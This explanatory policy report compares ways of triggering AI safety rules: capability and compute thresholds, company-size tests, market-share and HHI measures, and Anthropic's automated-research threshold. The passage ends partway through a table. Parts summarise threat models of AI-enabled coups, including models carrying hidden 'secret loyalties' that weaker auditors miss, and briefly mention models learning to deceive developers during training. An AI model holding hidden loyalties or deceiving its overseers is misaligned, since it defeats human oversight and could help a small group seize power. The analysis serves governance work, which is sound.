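# Triggers for AI safeguards based on who controls frontier AI

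## What a trigger is and what capability thresholds leave out

Most safety rules for advanced artificial intelligence take effect when a model becomes able to do something dangerous, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. Newer proposals would instead apply rules when one company or government holds the strongest AI and few others have anything like it. The worry is power concentration, in which a person or small group uses AI to gain power that others can no longer check.

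Either kind of rule needs a trigger, a stated condition that brings a duty or restriction into force once the facts satisfy it.

### Frontier developers and their safety frameworks

A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is an organisation that builds AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Many frontier developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the risks the company tests for and what it will do about them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Sixteen companies promised frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined them later. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the research organisation METR, which evaluates AI models.

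The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but legislators have since built on them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires a framework.

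Most frameworks centre on capability thresholds, which are triggers that take effect when a model can perform a specified dangerous task. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry when it can give novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits not to release such a model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A higher "Critical" threshold requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

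*Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, describes this as an "if-then" structure. If a model shows an ability that could enable extreme harm, the developer examines the model more closely and decides whether its safeguards are good enough to continue. This structure is attractive because a company can decide how to respond to a danger before the danger exists, without paying for safeguards years before they are needed.

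### The four parts of a trigger

Any trigger has four parts: what is measured, the level that counts, who measures it, and what happens when that level is reached. For its biology threshold, OpenAI measures how much help a model gives novices, and the level that counts is "meaningful" help. An internal group at the company approves the threat models behind the threshold. If a model reaches the threshold, OpenAI holds its release until safeguards are in place.

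A trigger can fail at any of the four, as existing frameworks show. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a group that rates such frameworks, scored the twelve against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. On the level that counts, every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. On who measures, seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. On what follows, most companies used phrases like "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development. The scores assess what companies promise in writing, and their practice may be better or worse.

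A rule about who controls AI would on paper replace only the thing measured, but in practice the other three parts change too. A developer can test its own model on its own computers, but it can't learn from those tests how far behind its rivals are, and it has an obvious interest in the answer.

### One holder or five

Suppose a model can find and exploit flaws in military software better than any team of human experts. Five rival companies might each have such a model, or one company might have it while its nearest competitor is two years behind. The model's test results are the same in both cases, so it crosses the same capability threshold, and the same safeguards against theft and against misuse by customers come into force.

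The danger that somebody will use the model to seize power depends on how many companies have it. If five do, the other four can search for the same flaws and help to close them, and a government can ask one developer to inspect another's work. Nobody outside a sole holder has equally strong tools. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, concludes that the risk of a coup is significantly higher if only one project is building frontier AI. A sole leader could become the main supplier of AI to the armed forces and also the only organisation with enough expertise to vet what it supplies. Auditors with weaker AI might miss a "secret loyalty", a hidden disposition in a model to serve one person's interests.

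Davidson and his co-authors do not regard five holders as safe, since executives or senior officials could still exploit their position inside any one of several equal projects. Capability also matters, because a monopoly on a weak model does not threaten a government. Davidson and his co-authors wrote in April 2025 that the systems they had in mind were far more capable than those that existed then. A sensible rule about control would therefore probably include a capability condition too, so that it applied only once the AI was capable enough to be a concern.

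Existing frameworks take some account of rivals, but for another purpose. Several developers assess "marginal risk", the danger that their model adds to what other available tools already make possible. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if a competitor has released a comparably capable system without comparable protection, provided the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Under this approach, a model may need more protection if no one else can match it than if many others can, so the number of holders is relevant. But the safeguards are still designed to protect against thieves, careless users and criminals, and the assessment leaves out the risk that the holder itself might pose.

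### How access could narrow

Forethought describes three ways in which advanced AI could make a coup easier. AI workers could replace soldiers and officials and openly obey one leader. Models could carry secret loyalties. A few people could also have exclusive access to the strongest capabilities, such as weapons design, cyber offence, strategic planning and persuasion. Exclusive access matters most for control-based rules because it doesn't require AI to be deployed in the army or civil service first, and it makes the other two routes easier. For example, an executive with better AI than any inspector can hide a model's secret loyalty that the inspector would otherwise find.

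The authors expect fewer projects to have access to frontier AI, for three reasons. First, costs are rising. They cite an estimate that the largest training run will cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027, and add that data centres could cost hundreds of billions. High upfront costs and low costs for each additional customer are typical of a natural monopoly. Second, progress could accelerate once AI can do AI research, so the first project to automate its research could pull ahead of the rest. Third, a government could merge projects, either for security or to pool computing power. A commission of the US Congress had already called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI. A project with a large enough lead could then protect it by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging them.

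The report supports its claim that the field was already narrow by noting that, as of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions. This is weak evidence because a leaderboard shows who came first but not how close the others were, and the argument depends on that gap. The three mechanisms are better read as a reasoned forecast than as a measured trend.

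Access to the best models can also narrow within a project. In 2025, many employees of a leading developer could use its newest models with few safety restrictions, and the public received more restricted versions some months later. The authors expect companies to limit access as capabilities grow more dangerous, but chief executives, heads of state and military leaders are in a position to demand exemptions. The need for human researchers is another check, since a laboratory that relies on hundreds of them has to let them use its best model. Once AI systems do the research, only the senior leaders may need access. They could then direct a very large workforce of AI systems and conceal how capable those systems were.

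The usual response to a dangerous capability is to restrict who can use it. This is a reasonable defence against criminals, but it is also one of the two ways access narrows inside a project. A capability threshold that works as intended can therefore leave fewer people with access to the strongest capabilities. As a remedy, Davidson and his co-authors favour sharing capabilities with several independent parties, which lowers the risk of domination by a few but raises the risk of misuse by many.

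### What counts as extreme concentration

A rule that took effect at every inequality of power would be useless, because companies and governments already hold unequal power. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, offer a narrower target with three components. First, AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power. They follow the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as the ability to secure favoured outcomes even when others resist. Second, the holder must use that power to severely disempower a majority of people. Third, the disempowerment must become entrenched, in an order that sustains itself and "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed".

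The components matter for the design of triggers because they become visible at different times. Market shares, stocks of chips and access to models are facts about acquisition, and an outsider could in principle observe them early. Disempowerment consists of conduct such as a coup, mass surveillance or the capture of a regulator. Entrenchment is an outcome, so a safeguard triggered by it would come too late. Control-based triggers therefore have to be based on acquisition, and they will sometimes catch a developer that has gained a great deal of power without abusing it. Whether that is acceptable depends heavily on what follows from the trigger. Having to admit inspectors after a false alarm is a tolerable burden, but a forced break-up of the company is a much heavier one.

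Stead and Hobbs's definition also covers a developer that makes its AI widely available but still captures nearly all of the economic benefit. Counting model owners would miss this concentration of power in one company because everybody has access to the model.

### How experts rank the risk

Experts in the best available survey placed power concentration close to the dangers that safety frameworks already cover. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, experts who said they knew about it divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The top level, "catastrophic",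 meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democratic norms.

| Measure for "power centralization" | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean severity, on a scale of 1 to 5 | 3.47, fourth of 24 risks |
| Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, existing practices | 18.0% (95% interval 12.1 to 24.8) |
| Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, pragmatic mitigations | 11% |
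| Experts who put it among their three greatest concerns | 23.5%, second of 24 risks |

The three risks above it on severity all scored 3.49, so its exact rank means little. Only weapons and cyberattacks drew more votes as a top concern, with 26.8 per cent.

The 18 per cent covers more than coups. The full category was "Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", so an expert who expected inequality to rise steeply could score it high without believing that anybody would seize a state. Saeri and colleagues also warn that their panel consisted of AI risk specialists with no record as forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. Forecasting tournaments that used a much stricter definition of catastrophe, 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent for 2030. The comparison between risks is more reliable than the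 percentages, since much of the same bias presumably affects all 24, and it suggests that specialists take concentrated power about as seriously as dangerous capabilities or cyberattacks.

### How far safety frameworks name it

The frameworks do not reflect that ranking. METR listed the threats that each of the twelve frameworks covered in December 2025, and power concentration is not on the list. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research recur throughout, and a few companies add manipulation, discrimination or loss of control over AI systems.

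Anthropic has since come closest with its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The version effective from 8 July has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. Anthropic justifies the research threshold partly by the prospect of "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". It recommends that developers at this threshold be able to show that even insiders with the greatest access could not use AI to cause a catastrophe, which would probably require controls on staff up to and including the chief executive. This is very nearly Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's concern about concentration within a project. However, the trigger is still what the model can do, and the controls on the chief executive are among the industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow alone.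 Its own plan at this threshold includes logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders.

There are good reasons to put a rule about who controls frontier AI somewhere other than a company's own framework, but not to go without one. According to the Frontier Model Forum, frameworks suit risks where a model adds to existing danger, the harm would be severe, a credible path leads to it, and the damage could be sudden or irreversible. A seizure of power would be severe and perhaps permanent, but it would depend on politics as much as on any model. Saeri and colleagues likewise assign the structural causes of concentrated power to competition policy, labour protection and governance, arguing that safeguards on a model cannot resolve them. A company is also badly placed to police its own dominance.

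### Five control-based triggers

A control-based trigger takes effect because of who holds frontier AI and how exclusively. The phrase is a description and has no standing in law. It covers five conditions:

- A market-share trigger takes effect when one company's share of a defined AI market, or the concentration of the market as a whole, passes a set figure.
- A compute-share trigger takes effect when one actor owns or uses more than a set part of a defined stock of AI computing power.
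- A lead trigger takes effect when competitors would need more than a set time to reach the leader's present capability, and Anthropic's policy already contains a voluntary commitment of this type.
- An exclusive-access trigger takes effect when one actor or very few can use the strongest capabilities while others lack them, even if the developer has never released the model.
- A mutual-dependence trigger takes effect when one developer and one government rely on each other so heavily that neither can easily refuse or replace the other.

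## Triggers on the model and triggers on the size of the company

Developers and lawmakers already use two other kinds of trigger. One depends on what the model can do or how much computing power went into training it. The other, called an entity-based trigger, depends on characteristics of the company, such as its revenue or research spending. A control-based trigger is worth the added burden only if these two leave much of the power-concentration risk uncovered.

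### The case for triggers on the model

A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is equally dangerous whether the company that owns it has forty employees or forty thousand. Because the danger comes from what the system can do, a capability threshold measures it directly, and the safeguards can match it. Such a threshold covers a tiny laboratory with a dangerous model but adds no duties for a supermarket chain that spends heavily on AI to forecast demand for milk.

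Other people can also repeat the tests. If a developer reports that its model fails at some dangerous task, a government institute or an outside evaluator can run the same task on the same model to check the result. No one can repeat a test to check a claim that a company has become too powerful.

Capability tests need a model to test, but a regulator may want to know about a dangerous model before training ends. The usual substitute is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of expert workshops in about 2023, argued that more training compute goes with greater capability for a given type of model, and that compute is fairly easy to define, measure and verify. They added that the most compute-intensive models then cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so a high threshold would automatically exempt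 small developers. Even so, they doubted that compute could work as a complete definition for long.

### Anthropic's automated-research threshold

The automated-research threshold in Anthropic's policy is the best test of how far a model trigger can address questions of power, because Anthropic wrote it partly with the global balance of power in mind. The threshold covers AI that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now, Anthropic evaluates models only on AI research, which it considers easier to assess and closer to what current systems do well.

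Either of two findings is enough to cross the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The second is "dramatic acceleration", for which Anthropic must observe or expect progress in AI capabilities at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has sustained without that help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

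Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding standard because progress compounds. Suppose compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so the "effective" scale of training grows ninefold. At double the rate, two years of progress would happen in one, and effective scale would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

Under a July 2026 revision, Anthropic would not count the acceleration test as met if AI tools did much of the research while other sources of progress dried up, leaving the overall pace unchanged. This is because a steady trend gives no particular reason to expect runaway improvement. The exclusion makes sense if the worry is an explosion in capability. But it matters for power, because leaders who no longer need most of their researchers have lost an important check on their conduct, whether or not progress has sped up. Only the replacement test would cover this case, and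 only once AI could replace every researcher.

Anthropic and its outside reviewers have struggled to tell when the company crossed the threshold. Its risk report of August 2026 estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by then.

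METR also estimated the trend up to October, finding that scores on Anthropic's index of model capabilities had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The interval includes values well below and well above a doubling. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily resolve this uncertainty. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers go faster.

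Zinner reports that on 10 November Anthropic told prospective investors in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had published a safety assessment in which it concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

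The two statements are compatible because acceleration is a property of the company's research over several models, so no test of a single model could have established it. The capability threshold closest to power concentration has therefore already become partly a trigger on the company, and it has lost much of the repeatability that made model triggers attractive.

Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to some plans of its own, including ambitious research on security and systematic checks for dangerous goals in its models. Zinner reports that the company is still "evaluating the implications". UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, citing TechCrunch, reports that the company is also considering a policy change that would preserve human control over the development of frontier models.

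At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive went further and proposed legislation that would include speed limits on self-improving AI (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reports that Anthropic itself will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. A waiting period is relevant to concentration because self-improvement is one way for a leader to pull away from its rivals. But Anthropic's wait is voluntary, and the same wait for every company would slow both the leader and its rivals.

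### How much of the power risk the threshold covers

The threshold does seriously address one part of the problem, the insider who uses a company's AI for his own ends. The recommended limits on insiders, including the chief executive, must account for internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product and for people who secretly modify a model. Anthropic expects developers would need an internal usage policy, along with compartments, controls or monitoring strong enough to stop staff from bypassing it.

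This would make several of the coup scenarios in Forethought's report harder to carry out. It leaves three large gaps.

First, the recommendation concerns catastrophic harm. Anthropic uses that phrase for the most severe outcomes, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". A coup in a major country would presumably qualify. But a company that lawfully becomes its government's only possible supplier of AI, or one that captures most of the economic gains from AI, may never cause such an event.

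Controls on insiders also assume that somebody is breaking the company's rules. If the chief executive and the board decide together to use their strongest model to plan a lobbying campaign against competitors, nobody has circumvented the usage policy, because the same people are responsible for it. At Anthropic, for example, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. The board and the trust must both give explicit approval only when the company's case relies heavily on the argument that other developers would impose much of the risk anyway. But the trust can ask for an external review, and a heavily redacted report on models above this threshold requires one.

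Finally, the threshold does not depend on rivals' pace. Anthropic compares its pace with its own past, so a company would face the same recommendations whether it alone doubled its pace or four rivals did too.

Even the insider controls are only a recommendation. By contrast, according to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In principle, the threshold would deal fairly well with a rogue executive if developers adopted every measure attached to it, but it would do little about a company whose dominance is lawful and agreed among its leaders.

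### Why training compute is a failing proxy

Some critics object to model triggers in general, not only to particular policies that use them. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should regulate frontier AI companies and put much less weight on the properties of individual models.

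Their main example is California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. No published research suggested that models became dangerous at that threshold. The bill's supporters mostly defended the threshold as a rough way to capture the generation after GPT-4, which people expected to be much larger.

That same month OpenAI released o1, a model taught by reinforcement learning (training by reward) to reason through a problem before answering. Such models perform better with more computing power and time per answer, and that extra computation doesn't count as training. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding and was almost certainly below the threshold. A few months later o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in those subjects.

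Training compute is also hard to define. Developers use models to generate artificial training data, so a regulator has to decide whether the computation behind the data counts. Training runs fail and restart from an earlier point, and someone has to decide whether to count the repeated work. If a deployed model keeps learning from its users, every conversation might count as training. In Ball and Ramakrishnan's hardest case, a covered model discovers a more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train a successor below the threshold. They argue that each of these questions has several defensible answers, and that different states could choose different ones.

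Companies would have a strong incentive to choose the answers that exempted them. Toner and Fist had warned of this with an example from banking. American financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, so people split large payments into smaller ones.

A compute threshold also becomes too broad over time. As computing gets cheaper, more developers cross a fixed line with models no longer near the frontier. SB 1047's drafters saw this problem and added a second condition, that the training compute cost at least $100 million. A regulator could keep updating the threshold, but Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that updating it won't help if what it measures no longer tracks capability.

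Their examples don't fully support that last claim. The mini models show that a small model can match a larger one in some subjects, but the company that made them was also training some of the largest models in the world. Training compute may therefore be a reasonable guide to which companies are at the frontier, even if it is a poor guide to which models are dangerous.

### What capability triggers do to testing

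Ball and Ramakrishnan think that writing the dangerous capability itself into the law, instead of a proxy for it, would create a perverse incentive. If a company is regulated only once it finds that its model can do something dangerous, it is better off not looking. The public relies heavily on developers to discover what their models can do, so a rule that discouraged testing could leave everyone knowing less about them.

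Timing is also a problem, because some dangerous properties, such as a tendency to deceive the developer, may appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. Researchers also disagree about which tests would reveal these properties and which results should cause alarm. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a main purpose of regulation at this stage is to help answer such questions, so it makes little sense to require an answer before the regulation can apply.

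A defender of capability thresholds can reply that the law could require testing. This is a good reply, but the law would still have to identify which developers must test without relying on the test results. The natural arrangement is for the law to use a measure of the company to determine who must test for dangerous capabilities, and then to set the safeguards each developer needs according to the capabilities it finds.

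### Risks that belong to no single model

Ball and Ramakrishnan's third argument bears most directly on power. Some of the risks at a frontier developer do not come from the properties of any one model:

- A foreign government steals a valuable algorithm that the developer guarded badly, and builds powerful models of its own.
- The developer quietly abolishes an internal body that was supposed to keep its leaders in check.
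- Hundreds of small models, each below any threshold, work together on a task that a single large model would find difficult.
- The developer uses a powerful model internally to make money on the financial markets, in combination with other models, staff and trading strategies.

An internal deployment like the one in the last example never reaches a customer. Its danger depends on how much money the developer has, what else it controls and who is watching. An inspector who examined only the model would learn very little about any of this.

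American law already treats some industries this way. It regulates drugs mainly product by product, because what a manufacturer does after a medicine leaves the factory does not usually make that medicine more dangerous. It regulates banks and insurers as institutions, often according to their size, because a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers resemble banks because their products change constantly and a flaw in one internal process can spread to every model the company builds.

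### The billion-dollar test

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose sample wording for a statute. It would cover any person or organisation that spent more than $1 billion on "covered" AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Covered research means work on general-purpose models, trained on broad data, with the express or foreseeable aim of matching or surpassing typical human reasoning across many kinds of task. Ball and Ramakrishnan present the $1 billion figure as an illustration, and say that lawmakers could choose another, count only spending on compute, or combine a spending test with a test on the model.

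A spending test has practical advantages. Companies already record their spending, and generalist legislators can follow changes in corporate budgets more easily than changes in training methods. The paper counts only five to ten frontier developers in the United States, so a small agency could focus on them. Start-ups would be exempt, so the cost of compliance would be less likely to drive out small competitors and concentrate the market further.

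Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what the covered companies would have to do. A light rule could require them to disclose how they train and test models, guard against insider threats and monitor important internal deployments. Intermediate options include requiring a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board. Under a heavy rule, the government could inspect the companies as continuously as it inspects nuclear power stations.

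A company might try to avoid the trigger by dividing its research among subsidiaries that each spend $900 million. Courts and regulators have dealt with this tactic before. Banking law, for example, has tests for companies under common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that so few companies are at the frontier that an attempt would be easy to notice. This is a fair answer for ordinary subsidiaries, but it may be weaker where two independent companies share research through a partnership.

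Ball and Ramakrishnan take another objection more seriously. If dangerous capabilities spread widely, companies that spend far less than $1 billion will have them, and a rule for the largest spenders will miss those companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they don't have a very good answer for developers behind the frontier. They argue only that the leading companies would still need rules of their own, and that society should invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. This gap is a serious weakness in guarding against biological weapons, and a reason to keep capability thresholds as well. It matters much less for power concentration, because a capability that hundreds of companies have does not give any one of them an exclusive advantage.

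### California's objection to measuring the developer

By then, California's governor had received contrary advice. After vetoing SB 1047, he had asked a group of academics for guidance. In their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) objected to generic developer-level thresholds. Headcount and total revenue, for example, reflect a company's whole business, so a rule based on either could burden a large company whose AI is harmless and miss a small laboratory at the frontier.

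Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper, which appeared three weeks later, largely avoids the first error because it counts only spending on general-purpose AI, so the supermarket chain remains exempt however many shops it has. The second error is still possible. A laboratory that reached the frontier on $300 million a year would not be covered until lawmakers lowered the spending threshold, and such an unusually efficient newcomer could surprise a regulator.

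Bommasani and colleagues still called thresholds imperfect but necessary. They advised lawmakers to decide what a policy is for before choosing a measure that suits it. They also wanted a way to replace the measure itself, as well as the number, when technology changes. By that standard, a spending test suits a law meant to make well-funded frontier developers more transparent, but rather poorly suits a law against monopoly on the strongest AI.

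### What legislators chose

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, uses both kinds of trigger. A company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in combined gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework.

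New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same two figures. Illinois's SB 315 also combines a training compute test with a revenue test.

The combination meets several of the earlier objections. The compute test excludes large companies that do not build frontier models, which a generic measure of size could have covered. The revenue test keeps small developers exempt as computing becomes cheaper, and counting affiliates makes it harder for a company to avoid the rules by splitting up. California's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, much as the expert report advised.

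But a developer has to meet both tests to count as a large frontier developer. A new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and almost no sales would be a frontier developer but not a large one. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test, by contrast, would cover it from the year it planned to spend the money. The compute threshold also still matters inside a large company. The framework that SB 53 requires applies to the company's frontier models, so a capable small model like o1-mini could fall outside it.

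Revenue can also understate a developer's power. A developer that kept its strongest model for its own use and sold only weaker ones might earn less than a competitor that sold all its models. The laws would still cover the developer if its sales were large enough, but its revenue wouldn't show that it had kept a stronger model for itself.

### Why size is not exclusivity

If five companies each spend $3 billion a year on frontier research, all five exceed the $1 billion line and have the same duties. If one of them then automates most of its research and moves two years ahead of the others, all five still have the same duties under a spending test the following year, although the leader now has capabilities that nobody else can match or check. If its four rivals later gave up, the test would cover only the leader, and its duties would still not change.

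Raising the figure, say to $5 billion, might single out one company, but that would be the biggest spender, which is not necessarily the most advanced developer. The Indian Express reports that METR's evaluators were confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. A developer can speed up through better research methods while its purchases of computing power follow their old trend.

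Toner and Fist came closer to measuring exclusivity when they distinguished two meanings of "frontier AI". It can mean any model above a fixed level of risk, or only the models at or beyond the current cutting edge. They preferred the second definition, which shifts with what everybody else has built. Under a narrow version of it, a company that pulled far ahead would soon be the only one covered. But they proposed it to give the government better information about new models, and the leader would have the same duties whether it was alone at the frontier or shared it with four other companies. A rule based on control would have to add duties as the number of companies at the frontier fell.

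A company's size can still help a regulator decide whom to watch. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that covered developers might have to regularly disclose any major new capabilities in the models they are training, storing or deploying, including unreleased ones. A regulator with five such disclosures could compare them and notice that one company was pulling ahead of the others. To act on this, it would need a rule based on how each company compares with the others.

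## Market share and the measures antitrust law uses

Under competition (antitrust) law, regulators already measure companies against their rivals to decide whether two companies may merge, whether one company dominates a market and whether a large online platform needs special rules. A market-share trigger would tie AI safeguards to one of these measures. The idea is inferred from precedent and is not an existing law or company policy, so its value depends on how well the precedents fit AI.

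### The case for acting before anyone proves abuse

The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue for early action in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In an ordinary antitrust case, an agency has to identify a particular abuse, take the company to court and win. This can take years, and in the meantime a dominant company can use its money and political influence to make regulation less likely. The judgment covers only that abuse, and American courts have narrowed many of the relevant doctrines over the past forty years.

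Narechania and Sitaraman would instead regulate the structure of the market in advance. For example, a regulator could bar a cloud provider from favouring its own AI models over those of its customers, or require it to separate the two businesses. The government could also offer its own computing power as a "public option". American law has long applied rules like these to networks and utilities that tend towards monopoly. They reject the objection that AI changes too fast to regulate, arguing that the industry keeps the same basic layers (chips, cloud computing, models and applications) however quickly its products improve.

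Some of the harms they describe are the usual concerns of competition lawyers, such as high prices and dominant companies that copy their customers' products. Others are close to power concentration and can occur even if nobody pays too much. An army that relies on a single model is exposed to every flaw in it, and a few AI companies could gain outsized influence over politics and public information.

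Europe has tried early action with the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that places standing duties on the largest online platforms. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) concludes that case-by-case enforcement would have taken much longer and cost more, if it had worked at all. The Commission was judging its own work, but the dates support its conclusion. It designated the first companies in September 2023, and they had to comply by March 2024. Disputes have continued, and by April 2026 the Commission had opened seven non-compliance proceedings, four of which were still running.

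The main objection is that a large share does not prove that a company is doing harm. In *The 2023 Merger Guidelines*, Hovenkamp (2024) criticises the current American merger rules for tending to treat empirical questions as issues of law. A share threshold is designed to do this, because regulators can check a share faster than they can investigate its effects. Whether that is a good trade-off again depends on how heavy the resulting duty is.

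### Whether frontier AI is a natural monopoly

The case for early action would be stronger if the market were bound to narrow to one company. A natural monopoly is a market that one company can supply more cheaply than several could. Narechania and Sitaraman think machine learning is a natural monopoly because of its high upfront costs and low costs per customer, which Forethought also points to. The company with the most customers can therefore spread its training costs most thinly.

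Some of their own figures weaken this argument. Meta used about $25 million worth of chips to train LLaMA-65B, one of its early language models. Microsoft might have needed more than 20,000 servers, at roughly $200,000 each, to offer ChatGPT to everyone who used its search engine, for a total of about $4 billion. The two figures concern different models, and the prices are several years old, but they show that serving customers on a large scale is expensive too. Two companies that split the customers would need about as many servers in total as one company serving them all, and only the training cost would double.

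The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) has more recent evidence of competition. From January 2024 to April 2026, the number of developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 to 47, and the number of active models rose from 22 to 453. Over the same period, the price of using a model of a given quality fell by nearly 80 per cent, or slightly more than half each year.

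The OECD also tracks an "AI Economic Frontier", made up of the models that offer the best performance for their price. Over about three years, the number of developers on this frontier rose from two to eight. They included established technology companies and newer AI specialists, and a place on the frontier typically lasted a few months.

These findings are good evidence that no company has a natural monopoly on AI models today, but weaker evidence about who has the strongest AI. A mediocre model can be on the economic frontier if it is cheap enough, so the eight developers on the frontier may not have equally capable models. The index also covers only models that customers can use through the cloud, not ones a developer keeps to itself. Falling prices don't rule out a monopoly either, because a monopolist may cut its prices if its costs are falling fast enough.

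The OECD still describes the model market as highly oligopolistic, meaning that a few companies dominate it, and expects the structural risks to grow. Leading companies own several layers of the industry, a few companies control scarce inputs, and models may increasingly help to improve their successors. Developers could also give favoured partners early access to their best models. Falling prices may not make AI cheaper to use, because AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, use far more computation per task.

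Both sides may be right about different periods. Investors can fund several laboratories through years of rising costs and changing leaders, until the next training run costs more than a second company could hope to earn back. This uncertainty supports having a trigger, because a well-designed one would impose no duties while the lead kept changing and would take effect if the number of competitors shrank.

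### How the HHI works

The standard measure of a whole market's concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all the companies in it. Suppose five companies have shares of 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5 per cent. The calculation is:

1,600 + 625 + 400 + 100 + 25 = 2,750

A monopoly scores 10,000 (100 × 100), and a market with many tiny companies scores close to zero. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score. Here the result is about 3.6, although the market has five companies. Squaring gives bigger companies extra weight, so the leader accounts for 58 per cent of the index with 40 per cent of the market.

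When two companies merge, the index rises by twice the product of their shares. If the leader bought the smallest company, the index would rise by 400 (2 × 40 × 5) to 3,150. If the two smallest companies merged, it would rise by 100 (2 × 10 × 5).

The HHI can give similar scores to markets where power is distributed differently. Two rivals with 50 per cent each score 5,000, while a market with one company at 70 per cent and three others at 15, 10 and 5 scores 5,250. The leader in the second market has no equal that could inspect its work or compete with it for a government contract, as each company in the first market does. A trigger based on the HHI would therefore also need a condition on the leader's own share.

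### What existing thresholds set off

The precedents differ in what they measure and, even more, in what follows.

| Rule and status | Level that counts | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| US merger presumptions (agency guidelines) | HHI above 1,800 after the merger, or a merged share above 30%; in both cases the HHI must rise by more than 100 | Agencies presume that the merger is illegal |
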